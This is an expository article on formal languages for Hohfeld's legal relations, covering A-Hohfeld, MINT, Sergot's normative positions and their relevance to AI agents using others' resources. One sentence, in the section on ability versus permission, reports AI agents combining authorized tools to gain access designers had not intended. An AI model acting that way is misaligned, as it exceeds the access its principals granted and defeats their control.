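# Machine-readable languages for rights, duties and powers, and their use for AI agents

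## Hohfeld's eight legal relations and what a machine needs in order to state them

A machine-readable rights language is a formal notation for stating who may do what, who owes what to whom, and who can change those arrangements, so that a computer program can draw conclusions from it. Logicians and lawyers have worked on such notations since the 1950s, at first mainly to clarify legal concepts and texts. Later work turned to checking whether organisations comply with regulations and to controlling access to files and services.

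AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user by calling tools and other software, give these notations a new use. An agent assembling a dataset soon reaches a file, an account or a service that belongs to somebody else. Access to a file does not establish what the user may legally do with it. The user may owe the owner a duty not to copy it, or the owner may have licensed copying but not resale, or may have offered terms that the user has yet to accept. The agent has to be given these facts, and everyday words such as "allowed" and "rights" do not distinguish between several of them.

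The usual tool for separating them comes from the American law professor Wesley Hohfeld. In *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*, Hohfeld (1913) complained that judges and scholars tried to reduce every legal relation to "rights" and "duties", and so drew conclusions that did not follow. He thought formal definitions of such basic notions were close to useless, so he set out eight relations in a table of "correlatives" and "opposites" and worked through cases. He wrote for law students, but students and professors alike have found the article hard to parse, according to the abstract of an annotated edition, *Wesley Hohfeld's Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*. The 1913 article is one of the most cited in law.

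### The eight relations

Each relation holds between two parties. Correlatives describe the same relation from each party's side. For example, Ann has a right that Ben return her bicycle if and only if Ben has a duty to Ann to return it. Opposites concern a single party, who always has exactly one of the two.

| Relation | Meaning | Everyday example | Correlative (the other party's side) | Opposite |
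|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (claim) | A claim that another party do, or not do, a certain thing | Ann lent Ben a bicycle until Friday and can insist on having it back then | Duty | No-right |
| Duty | What one party owes to a particular other party | Ben must give Ann the bicycle on Friday | Right | Privilege |
| Privilege (liberty) | The absence of a duty to a given party not to do something | A guest whose host said "help yourself" may eat the cake | No-right | Duty |
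| No-right | The absence of a claim that another party do, or not do, something | The host has no claim that the guest leave the cake alone | Privilege | Right |
| Power | The legal capacity to create, change or end legal relations by acting | A tenant can end a monthly tenancy by giving notice | Liability | Disability |
| Liability | Being open to having one's legal relations changed by another's power | The landlord loses the tenancy once the notice takes effect, like it or not | Power | Immunity |
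| Disability | The lack of a power | A neighbour who signs a contract to sell Ann's car cannot make the buyer its owner | Immunity | Power |
| Immunity | Protection from having one's legal relations changed by another | Ann still owns the car, whatever the neighbour signed | Disability | Liability |

"Liability" here has nothing to do with paying damages. The word "not" also needs care. A landowner who has promised a friend to walk on his own land has, towards that friend, both the privilege of entering and the duty to enter. Hohfeld saw no contradiction, because the privilege of entering rules out only a duty to stay off. Sergot, in *Normative Positions*, a survey of the logic that grew out of Hohfeld's table, writes the relations for two parties x and y and an act F as follows:

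- Right(x, y, F) ↔ Duty(y, x, F)
- Privilege(x, y, F) ↔ ¬Duty(x, y, not-F)
- No-right(x, y, F) ↔ Privilege(y, x, not-F)

The sign ↔ means "exactly when" and ¬ means "it is not the case that". The formulas show an asymmetry in Hohfeld's scheme that the logicians Stig Kanger and Lars Lindahl had noticed. A right and its correlative duty concern the same act, but a no-right and its correlative privilege concern opposite acts. If Ann has no claim that Ben come to dinner, Ben has the privilege of not coming. A programmer who copied Hohfeld's table without adding this "not" would get half of it wrong.

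Hohfeld thought the distinction lawyers most often missed was between a right and a privilege. He imagined the owners of a shrimp salad telling a man that he may eat it if he can, but that they do not promise to stay out of his way. The man has a privilege, so he wrongs nobody by eating the salad, but he has no right, so nobody wrongs him if an owner holds on to the dish so firmly that he gets nothing. The public is in much the same position when someone posts a photograph online under a free licence. Anyone may copy it, but the owner may still take down the server.

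Hohfeld then supposed that the man owns the salad but has contracted with one acquaintance never to eat it. He has lost the privilege of eating it towards that acquaintance but keeps it towards everybody else. So "he may eat the salad" is neither true nor false until one specifies towards whom. *Understanding Privacy by Formalizing It* (2026) expresses this in logic by treating a privilege as an ordinary permission directed at a particular party. Boer and Sileno (2026), in *Anchoring Distributed Agency*, likewise think it crucial for practical use to record both the party a norm addresses and the party whose interest it protects. They also note a difficulty with property, where the owner is easy to name but the people who owe the duty to keep off form an open class whose members a program cannot list one by one.

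Powers and the three relations grouped with them involve change over time. Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, call the first four relations static, since they fix what the law permits or requires of people, and the other four dynamic, since they concern who can change that. Hohfeld's example is a letter in which A offers to sell B some land for ten thousand dollars. Once the letter arrives, B has the power to bind both of them by posting an acceptance. If the land is worth fifteen thousand, Hohfeld estimated, that power is worth about five thousand to B, although neither of them is yet obliged to complete a sale. A can end the power by revoking the offer before B accepts.

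Hohfeld treated innkeepers similarly. He argued that an innkeeper is under a liability, and that a duty to take in a traveller arises only when the traveller applies and offers to pay. Other writers held that the innkeeper owes this duty to every traveller. The difference matters for a program that tracks events, because a language that has only duties must either record the duty before anybody has turned up or leave out the traveller's capacity to create it.

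Powers can also create further powers. Hohfeld observed that an owner who appoints a representative gives that person powers to sell the owner's property or to bind the owner by contract, and takes on the matching liabilities. He found the word "authority" ambiguous because people use it both for what passed between owner and representative and for the powers that result. In software, likewise, a stored record that a user clicked "approve" is only evidence that a power once came into being, just as Hohfeld considered a signed contract shown in court only evidence of the obligation. If the user has since withdrawn the approval by telephone, the power may be gone even though the record is unchanged.

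### Ability, permission and power in one sale

When an owner leaves a guitar with a broker, the broker's ability, power and permission to sell it are separate questions. The broker has the ability if the broker can hand the guitar to a buyer, which is a matter of fact. The broker has the power if the sale would make the buyer its owner. The broker has permission, or in Hohfeld's terms a privilege as against the owner, if the broker owes the owner no duty not to sell.

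With the guitar in the shop, power and permission can combine in four ways:

- The owner asked the broker to sell. The broker has the power and the permission.
- The owner said "display only", and the broker, who deals in guitars, sells it to an ordinary customer. The broker has broken a duty, yet the customer owns the guitar. Under the American sales rule that the Florida Senate publishes, leaving goods with a merchant who deals in goods of that kind gives the merchant power to transfer the owner's rights to a buyer in the ordinary course of business, whatever conditions the two had agreed. The New York State Senate publishes the same rule for New York.
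- The person who left the guitar, and asked for the sale, had stolen it. The broker owes that person no duty to refrain, but can pass on only the rights that the thief had, which do not include ownership. Towards the true owner the broker has no permission at all.
- A friend who does not deal in guitars is storing it and has promised not to sell. The friend has neither power nor permission.

If the guitar is locked in a safe and the key is lost, ability disappears in all four cases but the other two answers don't change, which makes eight combinations.

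*Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* (Marino, Sileno and colleagues, 2026) builds a formal model of a similar sale, loosely inspired by a reported dispute over a consigned Star Wars Lego collection. In its simplified version of the law, an insolvent broker loses the power to sell but can still carry out a sale, because the goods are still on the shelf. The mismatch is reversed after an ordinary sale, when the broker still has the power to sell but has no goods left. An older example of power without permission comes from canon law. As Sileno, Pascucci and Markovich point out in *Allowed, or enabled, that is the question*, ordained priests who leave the priesthood keep their sacramental powers and lose only the permission to use them.

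Computer systems mostly treat permission to act and the ability to act as the same thing. Sileno and colleagues cite the command that grants privileges to database users and the "Permit" result in XACML, a widely used access-control language. Both grant permission and make the action possible in one step. This does little harm within a single database, because the software can block forbidden actions. It fails when people or programs can reach a forbidden result by a route that no single check covers. Marino and colleagues give the example of the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, in which AI agents were authorized to use certain tools and could combine the tools' effects to gain access that the designers had not intended.

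### Notation for "must", "may" and "sees to it that"

Most of the formal work uses a few symbols from modal logic, the branch of logic that deals with words such as "necessarily" and "ought". For any statement A, the formula OA means "it is obligatory that A", and PA means "it is permitted that A". Logicians define the second from the first:

PA = ¬O¬A

PA means that A is permitted, in the sense that there is no obligation for A not to happen. Leaving a car in a street is permitted in this sense if nothing obliges the driver to keep the car out, even if nobody has granted permission. Whatever is obligatory is also permitted, at least while the obligations do not contradict one another, so P does not mean "optional". If A stands for parking, "parking is optional" is written PA ∧ P¬A, where ∧ means "and". An access system that refuses every request no rule mentions uses a stricter idea of permission,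 which requires an explicit grant.

A third symbol, E, identifies who acts. E_x F means "party x sees to it that F". In Sergot's library example, R stands for "the book is back by the due date" and b is the borrower, so O E_b R means that b must see to it that the book is back by then. The formula does not specify how, for example by post or in person. E_b R implies R, so a failed attempt does not count. The position of "not" again changes the meaning: ¬E_b R means that b does not bring about the return, while E_b ¬R means that b makes sure the book stays out.

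With these pieces one can state the protection that the man with the salad lacked. Let a and b be neighbours and F the statement that a fence stands between their gardens. Then

P E_a F ∧ ¬P E_b ¬F

says that a may put up a fence and that b may not see to it that there is none. Sergot calls this a partial rendering of a's "right" to a fence, since b might get in the way in other respects. Even so small a vocabulary allows far more distinct arrangements between two people than the four that Hohfeld named.

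The formula O E_b R does not show whether b owes the book to the library or to the next reader in the queue. Lindahl proposed that x owes y a duty that F when, necessarily, if F fails then y is wronged by x. This identifies the second party but leaves "wronged by" undefined. On a rival account, y is the person with the power to sue, but Sergot objects that people can also start lawsuits without having a claim. O and P also cannot express legal power, which needs rules on which acts count as changing which relations.

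A language that covered all eight of Hohfeld's relations would need to represent two parties, an act and its negation, and how acts change relations. Many policy languages only mark an action on an asset as permitted, prohibited or obligatory, often without identifying the party to whom a duty is owed.

### Three jobs for a rights language

How much of this a language needs depends on what it is used for. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller, 2025) follows legal theory in separating interpretation (what a norm means), qualification (which legal category the facts fall under) and assessment (whether the case complies). People can dispute interpretation and qualification in court. Once somebody has written both down formally, a program can do the assessment without ambiguity.

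Some languages help people interpret rules. A lawyer can use them to find the hidden choices in a text while analysing or drafting it, and a list of unanswered questions is a good result. Others compute what follows from the rules and a series of events, such as who now owes what or whether anyone has broken a rule. A third group is for deciding requests for access or use, where an evaluator must answer before the action goes ahead and often doesn't need the reasons behind the rules. An AI agent that tries to open another person's file first needs a decision on its request. If it then accepts the owner's terms on its user's behalf, new duties may arise, and only a language from the second group can track them.

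The main languages fall along this range:

- A-Hohfeld, which Layman Allen and Charles Saxon developed in publications of 1986 and 1993, is a tool for analysing legal texts and exposing their possible readings.
- Sergot's theory of normative positions (2001) also serves analysis, and extends work that Kanger began in 1957 and Lindahl took further in 1977.
- eFLINT, which van Binsbergen and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam introduced in 2020, computes how events change duties and powers, and its developers have used it to judge past cases, monitor running software and generate access policies.
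- LegalRuleML, a standard of the industry consortium OASIS since 2021, sits between analysis and computation: it is a format for recording legal rules with their exceptions and sources, so that other programs can reason with them.
- XACML, which OASIS first issued in 2003 and whose version 3.0 dates from 2013, decides access requests, and keeps the policies apart from the software so that administrators can change them without reprogramming it.
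- ODRL, a recommendation of the web standards body W3C since 2018, states the terms on which people may use assets such as images and datasets, and leaves it largely to implementers how a program should decide a particular use.

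## Allen and Saxon's A-Hohfeld language and the MINT interpretation system

Layman Allen, a law professor at the University of Michigan, and Charles Saxon, of Eastern Michigan University, built their language for people who write and read legal rules in English. They did not want to remove every imprecise word. The American sales code, for example, requires certain acts to happen "seasonably" and leaves a judge to decide whether five hours or five weeks was soon enough. Allen and Saxon (1994) point out in *Controlling Inadvertent Ambiguity in the Logical Structure of Legal Drafting* that drafters often choose such vagueness on purpose, because it helps them reach a political compromise, hand a decision to a court or agency, or let the law adapt without new legislation.

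Allen and Saxon worried about imprecision in words such as "if", "unless", "and" and "shall", which carry the logical structure of a rule. Each has a few distinct meanings that a logician can define exactly, and a drafter who means one of them often fails to notice that a reader may take another. From nearly four decades of reading legal texts, they concluded that this structural ambiguity is mostly accidental. They gave clear examples but no count to support that conclusion.

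One is a company by-law under which a director "shall not vote for the election of officers" unless present at the meeting. Suppose an absent director sends in a vote anyway. Allen and Saxon list four readings of "shall not vote", which differ in whether the vote counts and whether the director did wrong:

| Reading of "shall not vote" | Does the vote count? | Did the director break a duty? |
|---|---|---|
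| The director MUST NOT vote | Left open | Yes |
| The director has POWER to vote but MUST NOT exercise it | Yes | Yes |
| The director lacks POWER to vote, and MAY BUT NEED NOT go through the motions | No | No |
| The director lacks POWER to vote, and MUST NOT go through the motions | No | Yes |

A program that casts votes for an absent director could avoid a violation under all four readings by not voting, but a program that counts the votes must be programmed with the reading that applies. "Unless" is also ambiguous. It may only bar absent directors from voting, or it may also mean that directors who are present "shall" vote, in which case a director who attends but abstains breaks the by-law.

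### Thirty-five words in capitals

A-Hohfeld, short for Allen-Hohfeld, is a list of 35 defined terms. Drafters write them in capitals, so that a reader can tell a defined MUST from an ordinary "must". The terms fall into five groups:

- eight connectives between sentences, such as IF ... THEN, AND, and BUT OTHERWISE
- six connectives within a sentence, such as MUST, NEED NOT, and MAY BUT NEED NOT
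- four operators that apply to whole sentences, such as IT IS FORBIDDEN THAT
- Hohfeld's eight relations, from RIGHT to IMMUNITY
- nine extended relations, namely a CONDITIONAL version of each of the eight, and DISCRETION, which combines a PRIVILEGE to do something with a PRIVILEGE not to do it

The definitions below are slightly shortened. The letters x and y stand for parties, b for an act and r for any legal relation:

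- **RIGHT.** x has a RIGHT that y do b when the following holds: IF y does not do b, THEN y has violated x's RIGHT, AND the legal system will give x a remedy against y.
- **DUTY.** y has a DUTY to x to do b when x has a RIGHT that y do b.
- **PRIVILEGE.** x has a PRIVILEGE with respect to y to do b when y has no RIGHT that x NOT do b.
- **POWER.** x has POWER to create r when r does not yet hold, it is naturally possible for x to do a certain act, AND IF x does that act THEN r comes into being.
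- **CONDITIONAL RIGHT.** x has a CONDITIONAL RIGHT that y do b when x does not yet have the RIGHT, AND some naturally possible event would fulfil a condition, AND the fulfilment of that condition would create the RIGHT.

If Ann lends Ben a bicycle until Friday, then on Wednesday she has only a CONDITIONAL RIGHT that he return it. Ben has a PRIVILEGE with respect to her to keep it that day, because doing so violates nothing and no court would give her a remedy. When Friday arrives, the condition is fulfilled, and from then on Ann has a RIGHT that Ben return the bicycle and he has a DUTY to return it. If she had lent it "until I ask for it back", she would have had POWER instead, because she could create the RIGHT herself by asking.

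A drafter can also deliberately leave out a party by choosing a different term. DUTY names both the party who must act and the party to whom the act is owed, MUST names only the party who must act, and FORBIDDEN names neither. This makes the omission explicit, unlike in many policy languages.

A small mistake in the notation can reverse the meaning of a definition. In the 1994 list, the expanded definition of FORBIDDEN places the violation in the case where the act does *not* happen, which makes it identical to the definition of OBLIGATORY. A later version of the list moved the "NOT".

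### Powers that create powers

That later version, the LEGAL RELATIONS Language, had 43 defined terms by November 1997. Allen (1998), in *Some Examples of Using the Legal Relations Language in the Legal Domain*, defines a legal relation recursively, that is, by giving a starting point and rules for building more:

1. Any statement of a DUTY is a LEGAL RELATION.
2. Whatever is equivalent to a LEGAL RELATION, or is the negation of one, is a LEGAL RELATION too.
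3. If LR is a LEGAL RELATION, then so is a person's POWER to create LR, and so is a CONDITIONAL relation that creates LR when some condition is met.
4. Nothing else is a LEGAL RELATION.

The third rule can apply to its own results, so there is no limit to the number of relations. Hohfeld's letter offering land for sale needs three layers on top of a duty, because posting the letter is itself the exercise of a power, whose effect waits for the letter to arrive:

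POWER(A posts the offer, CONDITIONAL(the letter arrives, POWER(B accepts, DUTY(A transfers the land to B))))

The second rule covers how relations end. Revoking a permission amounts to creating the negation of a relation, so the language needs no separate operator for revocation.

Allen applied this layering to *Baird v. Gimbel*, a well-known American contract case from 1933. Gimbel, a supplier, mailed an offer to sell linoleum at a price based on a mistaken estimate. Gimbel noticed the error on the day the offer arrived and withdrew the offer by telegram, but Baird, a building contractor, had used the price in a bid for public work before the telegram came. Baird won the work, accepted Gimbel's offer and sued when Gimbel refused to deliver.

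In Allen's analysis, a supplier has several powers to make an offer, and the dispute was about which one Gimbel had exercised. The court read the letter as giving Baird a power to accept and leaving Gimbel a power to revoke until Baird accepted. Each of Baird's three arguments assumed an offer that restricted Gimbel's power to revoke or let Baird's bid count as an acceptance. Judge Learned Hand rejected all three because they would have bound Gimbel while leaving Baird free to buy elsewhere.

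The diagrams do not show which offer the letter made. Allen treated that question as a choice between protecting suppliers from haggling after the award and protecting contractors who rely on quoted prices. He also used the diagrams to design another arrangement, modelled on a Californian law. Under it, a contractor who names a supplier in its bid ends the supplier's power to revoke, and must accept the supplier's offer if it wins the work.

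### Thirty readings of one treaty article

The longest example in Allen and Saxon's 1994 article is Article 235 of the treaty that founded the European Economic Community. It covers cases where Community action proves necessary to reach one of the Community's objectives but the treaty has not provided the powers. The Council "shall" then take the appropriate measures, acting unanimously on a proposal from the Commission and after it has consulted the European Parliament. They put four questions to this sentence:

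| Wording | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| "If" | What follows when action is unnecessary, or the treaty has already provided the powers? | Nothing, or the opposite of "shall" |
| The procedure | What follows when the vote is not unanimous, or the proposal or the consultation is missing? | Nothing, or the opposite of "shall" |
| "Shall" | What does the Council have when the conditions are met? | A duty; a power it must use; a power it may but need not use |
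| The opposite of "shall" | What does the Council have when they are not met? | MAY BUT NEED NOT act; MUST NOT act; or one of four combinations of having or lacking POWER with being free, or forbidden, to try to use it |

The answers combine in 2 × 2 × 3 × 6 = 72 ways, but many of these combinations make no sense. If the article provides nothing for the cases where its conditions fail, the opposite of "shall" doesn't matter, and only the three meanings of "shall" itself remain.

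In the other three combinations of answers to the questions about "if" and the procedure, the opposite matters. A plain duty goes with the two opposites that do not mention power. A power that the Council must use goes with all four opposites, and a power that it may but need not use goes with only three, because the fourth would give the same result whether or not the conditions were met. Each combination therefore has 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 readings, which makes 27 for the three combinations and 30 with the first three readings.

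One of the thirty, in slightly shortened form, runs:

IF
1. Community action has proved necessary to attain a Community objective, AND
2. the treaty has not provided the powers, AND
3. the Commission has sent the Council a proposal, AND
4. the Council is acting on it unanimously, AND
5. the Council has consulted the Parliament,

THEN
6. the Council has POWER to take appropriate measures, which it MAY BUT NEED NOT exercise,

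BUT OTHERWISE
7. the Council lacks that POWER and MUST NOT do anything that would exercise it.

Under this reading, if the Council skips the consultation, its measure has no legal effect and it has also broken a duty. Other readings among the thirty treat the procedure as a one-way condition, so the article does not settle what happens when the Council fails to consult the Parliament. The reading on which "shall" imposes only a duty is also odd, because the article would oblige the Council to act without stating that it can, in exactly the cases where the treaty has not provided powers.

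Besides the thirty unambiguous versions, Allen and Saxon counted 44 that keep part of the ambiguity, since a drafter can settle one question and leave another open. They did not argue for any one reading or want drafters to remove every ambiguity. All of these versions leave "necessary" and "appropriate" as vague as they are in the treaty.

### Turning the questions into a program

Computer programs that advise on law usually start from one reading of a statute. Allen and Saxon (1991), in *More IA needed in AI*, objected that the reading is only one of many the text allows, and described a prototype, MULTINT, that offered users the alternatives. Its successor was MINT, short for Multiple INTerpretation-assistance, which works as follows:

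1. A person studies the rules, looks for structural ambiguities and writes them into an input file as multiple-choice questions.
2. MINT interviews a user about the text. Each answer can carry links to arguments and court decisions that support it, and the user can add an answer that the builder overlooked.
3. From the answers, MINT writes out the chosen reading in IF ... THEN form and draws it as an arrow diagram.
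4. MINT then interviews the user about the facts of a case, and reports what follows under that reading and why.

Steps 1 and 2 deal with what the rule means, and step 4 applies it. The program automates only the later work. Allen called detecting ambiguities the hardest and most important part of building such a system, and the quality of everything that follows depends on it.

Allen's example is a sentence in the American Freedom of Information Act on when a government agency must release documents free or at a reduced charge. The agency must do so if disclosure is in the public interest "because" it is likely to add significantly to public understanding of the government's "operations or activities" and "is not primarily in the commercial interest of the requester". Allen found seven ambiguities, in how much of the sentence "and", "because" and "or" apply to and in what "if", "because",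 "shall" and the opposite of "shall" mean. Together these allow 2,016 combinations of readings, of which 210 are real interpretations.

In the reading he wrote out, an agency has the power to waive the charge and must use it whenever a requester passes the test. If the requester fails, the agency lacks the power and must not act as though it had it. A user who instead answers that "shall" gives the agency a power it may choose not to use will get a rule under which nobody can insist on a waiver.

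The reading of "and" could have changed the result of a real case. On one reading, a requester must show both a contribution to public understanding and the absence of a commercial motive. On the other, the absence of a commercial motive is enough. In *Larson v. CIA* (1988), a federal appeals court found no sign that Larson, who had asked the CIA for information about a defector, had a commercial interest. The court still upheld the refusal to waive the fees because it assumed that both tests applied. Allen would store the decision in MINT as support for the reading that requires both. With both tests applied, Larson lost because of the vague word "significantly", which structural questions do not settle.

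In *A-Hohfeld* (1993), Allen and Saxon applied the same method to the 1982 library regulations of Imperial College, London, and found 2,560 structural interpretations of the four-sentence text.

These totals multiply with each question and include readings that no librarian or court would defend. In the information example, one answer is that disclosure must be likely to contribute to the government's activities, rather than to public understanding of them. The totals also depend on which questions the builder thought to ask. They measure how much the grammar leaves to the reader's common sense, and a program that picks one reading without reporting it has made all of those choices.

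### Where the definitions give odd answers

Under the definition of RIGHT, a right exists only if there is a remedy for its violation. Many lawyers would say that a debt survives after the time limit for suing has passed, and that only the means of enforcing it is lost. In A-Hohfeld the debtor has no DUTY, so a program that checked only for duties would treat the debt as if it had never existed. The 1994 definition also wrongly implied that every violation leads to a remedy, although most injured people never go to court. Allen later changed it so that the legal system provides a remedy only if the injured party sues.

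The definition is also circular as printed, since the phrase "has violated x's RIGHT" appears in the definition of RIGHT. Allen (1974), in *Formalizing Hohfeldian Analysis to Clarify the Multiple Senses of 'Legal Right'*, had avoided the circle by treating "there is a violation" as shorthand for a list stating that norm 1 has been broken, or norm 2, and so on through the legal system. Whoever writes the rules has to supply that list, because the definition gives the consequences of a violation but doesn't identify what counts as one.

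Under the definition of POWER, a vandal has POWER to create a duty to pay for a window, because the duty does not yet exist, breaking the window is possible, and breaking it creates the duty. Most lawyers would call breaking the window a wrong and keep "power" for acts such as selling or appointing. Allen seems to have accepted at least part of this result, because his redesigned version of the linoleum sale gave Gimbel a POWER to refuse delivery and so create its own duty to pay damages. His 1998 definition adds that the legal system must treat the act as an exercise of POWER. This could exclude the vandal, but it uses POWER to define POWER.

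A person has a POWER only if it is naturally possible to use it, so the legal concept depends partly on ability. How much it does depends on the meaning of "naturally possible". In 1974 Allen counted anything consistent with the laws of nature as naturally possible. On that test, a broker who has lost the key to the safe holding the guitar still has POWER to sell it, because finding the key is consistent with the laws of nature. But the same article explains power through acts within a person's "volitional control", and a broker who cannot reach the guitar might fail that stricter test. On either test, the language cannot state that someone has the legal power to do something but lacks the practical ability. Later process models record the two separately.

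IMMUNITY means only a lack of POWER, and a POWER to create a legal relation exists only while that relation does not. This causes a problem once a landlord has validly raised the rent, because the tenant's duty to pay the higher amount then counts as having IMMUNITY from being created by the landlord. Allen's IMMUNITY attaches to the relation rather than protecting a person, as Hohfeld's did, and it can exist after the harm is done.

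### What "if" has to mean

The definitions of POWER and RIGHT both depend on IF, and they fail if a programmer reads it as in textbook logic, where "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. Suppose Ann's neighbour could sign a contract to sell her car but never does. "If the neighbour signs, the buyer becomes the owner" is then true simply because the neighbour does not sign. Since signing is possible and the buyer does not already own the car, the neighbour has POWER to sell it, and so does everyone else who could sign such a contract but does not. RIGHT also fails, because anything a person happens to do becomes something the person owed. A-Hohfeld's English definition of IF ... THEN does not prevent this, since it adds only that the statement gives no information about B when A is false.

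The answer lies in the underlying logic, which Allen worked out for obligations in 1974. Following the logician Alan Anderson, he wrote "it is obligatory that p" as "if not p, then there is a violation". He then tested eight logical systems against six requirements. Four of the requirements listed conclusions that should not be provable, for example that anything that happens ought to be permitted.

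Textbook logic does prove that if p happens, it ought to be permitted that p. Suppose that p happens. If p is not permitted, then by definition its happening is a violation. So the statement "if p is not permitted, there is a violation" is true, and that is the definition of "it ought to be permitted that p". As Allen noted, under this logic a legislature would be forbidden to prohibit anything that people actually do.

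Anderson and Nuel Belnap had developed a relevance logic, in which "if A then B" holds only if B can be derived using A. Each assumption in a proof gets a number, and each step carries the numbers of the assumptions it used. "If A then B" is proved only when B carries A's number. The fact that the neighbour has not signed therefore does not prove that the neighbour's signature would make the buyer the owner. That would require a rule leading from the signature to ownership, and the law contains none.

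Relevance alone did not satisfy all six requirements. Anderson and Belnap's strict version made every obligation logically necessary, which would mean, for example, that Michigan could not have existed without its state income tax. A looser version again implied that whatever happens ought to be permitted. Allen's eighth system met all six requirements using what he called natural implication, in which "if A then B" must itself follow from the laws of nature.

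Two doubts remain about that solution. Allen's only evidence that the four unwanted conclusions cannot be proved was that people who knew the system had failed to prove them. The definition also derives Michigan's tax from the laws of nature, unless that phrase is read broadly enough to include the law of Michigan.

The 1974 article left power, liability, disability and immunity for later work. Saunders (1990), in *A Formal Analysis of Hohfeldian Relations*, rewrote Allen's system in a different notation with an equivalent set of inference rules, and added the logic needed to represent changes in legal relations. Saunders aimed to formalize all of Hohfeld's terms in a single system where the relations Hohfeld required among them can be proved.

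### Completeness and use

In 1998 Allen believed that the LEGAL RELATIONS Language could describe every possible legal state of affairs, every change from one to another, every legal rule and every legal argument. Nobody can prove this, he wrote, but a single counter-example would refute it. Since the late 1950s he had been challenging colleagues and students to find a state of affairs or a change that an earlier fragment of the language could not describe, and none had succeeded.

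That is weaker support than it sounds, because the operators leave the contents of duties and conditions unanalysed, so whatever they cannot handle can go inside as plain text. "Ben has a DUTY to Ann to take reasonable care of the bicycle until Friday" is a well-formed statement, but a program that stores it cannot work out what reasonable care is or whether Friday has passed. Allen and Saxon had named time and action as concepts still to be added. The 1998 list has terms for an act done by someone and for someone, but none for time. Markovich (2019), who offered a new account of Hohfeld's relations, including power, found that their formalization was still unresolved in various ways a century after Hohfeld.

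The published uses were mostly demonstrations by Allen and Saxon. Besides the MINT systems, Allen proposed that law students summarize cases as diagrams of changing legal relations, and he drew the first such "lean brief" for *Larson*. The diagram highlighted that Larson had sued before appealing within the CIA. The court had put this point in a footnote, but Allen thought it was enough to decide the case.

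Allen expected drafters, judges and practising lawyers to benefit as more of them became fluent in the language, and he and Saxon were putting puzzles and games on the internet to teach it. Fluency was a lot to ask, and someone had to find the ambiguities in each new statute by hand. Researchers now also give similar translation work to language models.

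## Sergot's enumeration of normative positions and the Norman-G program

MINT's questions covered only the ambiguities its builder had noticed. Marek Sergot, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, worked on a way to derive such questions from logic. The analyst names the parties and the outcomes that matter, and a procedure lists every logically possible combination of permissions and obligations among them. Exactly one entry is true in any given situation, so an analyst who works through the list cannot overlook a case the chosen vocabulary can express.

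The library rule that a borrower must return a book by the due date shows why a list helps. Sergot points out that if another reader finds the book on a train, the rule is compatible with three positions for that reader, who could be required to see that the book is returned, permitted but not required to do so, or forbidden to do so. Most people would guess the second, but someone has to specify the position for a program that advises library users, because it lacks this common sense.

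### Kanger's and Lindahl's lists

Kanger began in 1957 with one outcome F, such as a fence between two gardens, and the symbols O ("it is obligatory that") and E ("sees to it that"). Four statements about one party, a, can each be true or false: a must see to it that there is a fence, a must see to it that there is none, a must not see to it that there is a fence, and a must not see to it that there is none. Affirming or denying each gives sixteen combinations, of which six are consistent.

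Two parties with six types each make 36 pairs, ten of which are contradictory because one party must bring about an outcome while the other may bring about its opposite. For example, if a must make sure that there is a fence, b cannot be permitted to make sure that there is none. This left Kanger with 26 types of relation, compared with the four Hohfeld had named.

The logician David Makinson showed in 1986 that Kanger's types are maxi-conjunctions. A maxi-conjunction affirms or denies every statement in a given set, joining the results with "and", and is consistent. In any situation, exactly one of the maxi-conjunctions from a set is true. Because the definition does not depend on how the list of types is produced, researchers could later look for faster ways to produce it.

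Lindahl noticed in 1977 that one of Kanger's six types covers two different situations. A judge may send a defendant to prison and may see to it that the defendant stays out, but may not leave the case undecided. A neighbour may put up a fence, may see to it that there is none, and may also do nothing about it. Both fall under the same type because Kanger's vocabulary has no statement about whether a party may do neither. Adding that statement gives each party seven types. Of the 49 pairs, 14 contain the same kind of contradiction as before, which leaves 35.

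These 35 still describe the two parties one at a time. No combination of statements about each of two neighbours alone can express a rule that at least one of them must put up a fence, without obliging either in particular. Lindahl therefore made a second list, with 127 entries, that considers what the two parties do jointly.

### The count

The numbers 7 and 127 follow from one simple rule. Sergot proves the general form of it, and the method takes three steps:

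1. List the ways in which the parties can act, so that the ways exclude each other and cover everything that could happen.
2. Mark each way as permitted or not permitted.
3. Discard the case in which nothing is permitted.

With n ways of acting there are 2^n ways of marking them, and one of these goes, so there are 2^n − 1 positions. Obligations need no marks of their own, since an act is obligatory when every permitted way includes it. One neighbour and one fence give three ways of acting and hence Lindahl's seven types:

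| May see to it that there is a fence | May see to it that there is none | May do neither | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Free to decide or to leave the matter alone |
| Yes | Yes | No | Must settle it one way or the other, like the judge |
| Yes | No | Yes | May put up a fence, may not rule one out |
| No | Yes | Yes | May rule out a fence, may not put one up |
| Yes | No | No | Must see to it that there is a fence |
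| No | Yes | No | Must see to it that there is none |
| No | No | Yes | Must keep out of the matter |

The same rule reproduces the other counts:

| What the analyst distinguishes | Ways of acting | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| Only whether there is a fence, whoever is responsible | 2 | 3 |
| One party, who brings about a fence, brings about its absence, or does neither | 3 | 7 |
| The same, with "does neither" split by whether there is a fence | 4 | 15 |
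| Two parties acting jointly | 7 | 127 |
| The same, with "neither of them does anything" split by whether there is a fence | 8 | 255 |

The three positions in the first row are obligatory, forbidden and optional. Two parties have seven joint ways of acting. There are nine pairs, but two are impossible because one party would bring about a fence at the same moment as the other brought about its absence.

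The split in the third row is Sergot's refinement of Lindahl, and it matters when a rule concerns how an outcome comes about. For example, a rule may let a neighbour put up a fence, prevent one or do nothing, but require that any fence there be the neighbour's own work. Lindahl's seven types cannot express this requirement, but Sergot's fifteen can.

Step 3 is somewhat doubtful because it assumes that the rules always leave the parties at least one way to comply. Real rulebooks sometimes leave none, for example when one regulation requires a fence and another bans it. In the theory, such a clash is an inconsistency to repair, so no position represents it. The count also relies on the principle that "A or B" is permitted exactly when A is permitted or B is. Under weaker logics of obligation, which some logicians prefer, the list of positions is longer.

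Kanger and Lindahl listed the possible positions for at most two parties and one outcome. Sergot's generalisation, published in 2001, covers any number of parties and outcomes and does not depend on a particular logic of obligation or action. Covering several outcomes matters because permission for each of two outcomes does not imply permission for both. For example, two neighbours may each be allowed to put up a fence at the front or at the back, but not both. The earlier lists cannot represent this restriction.

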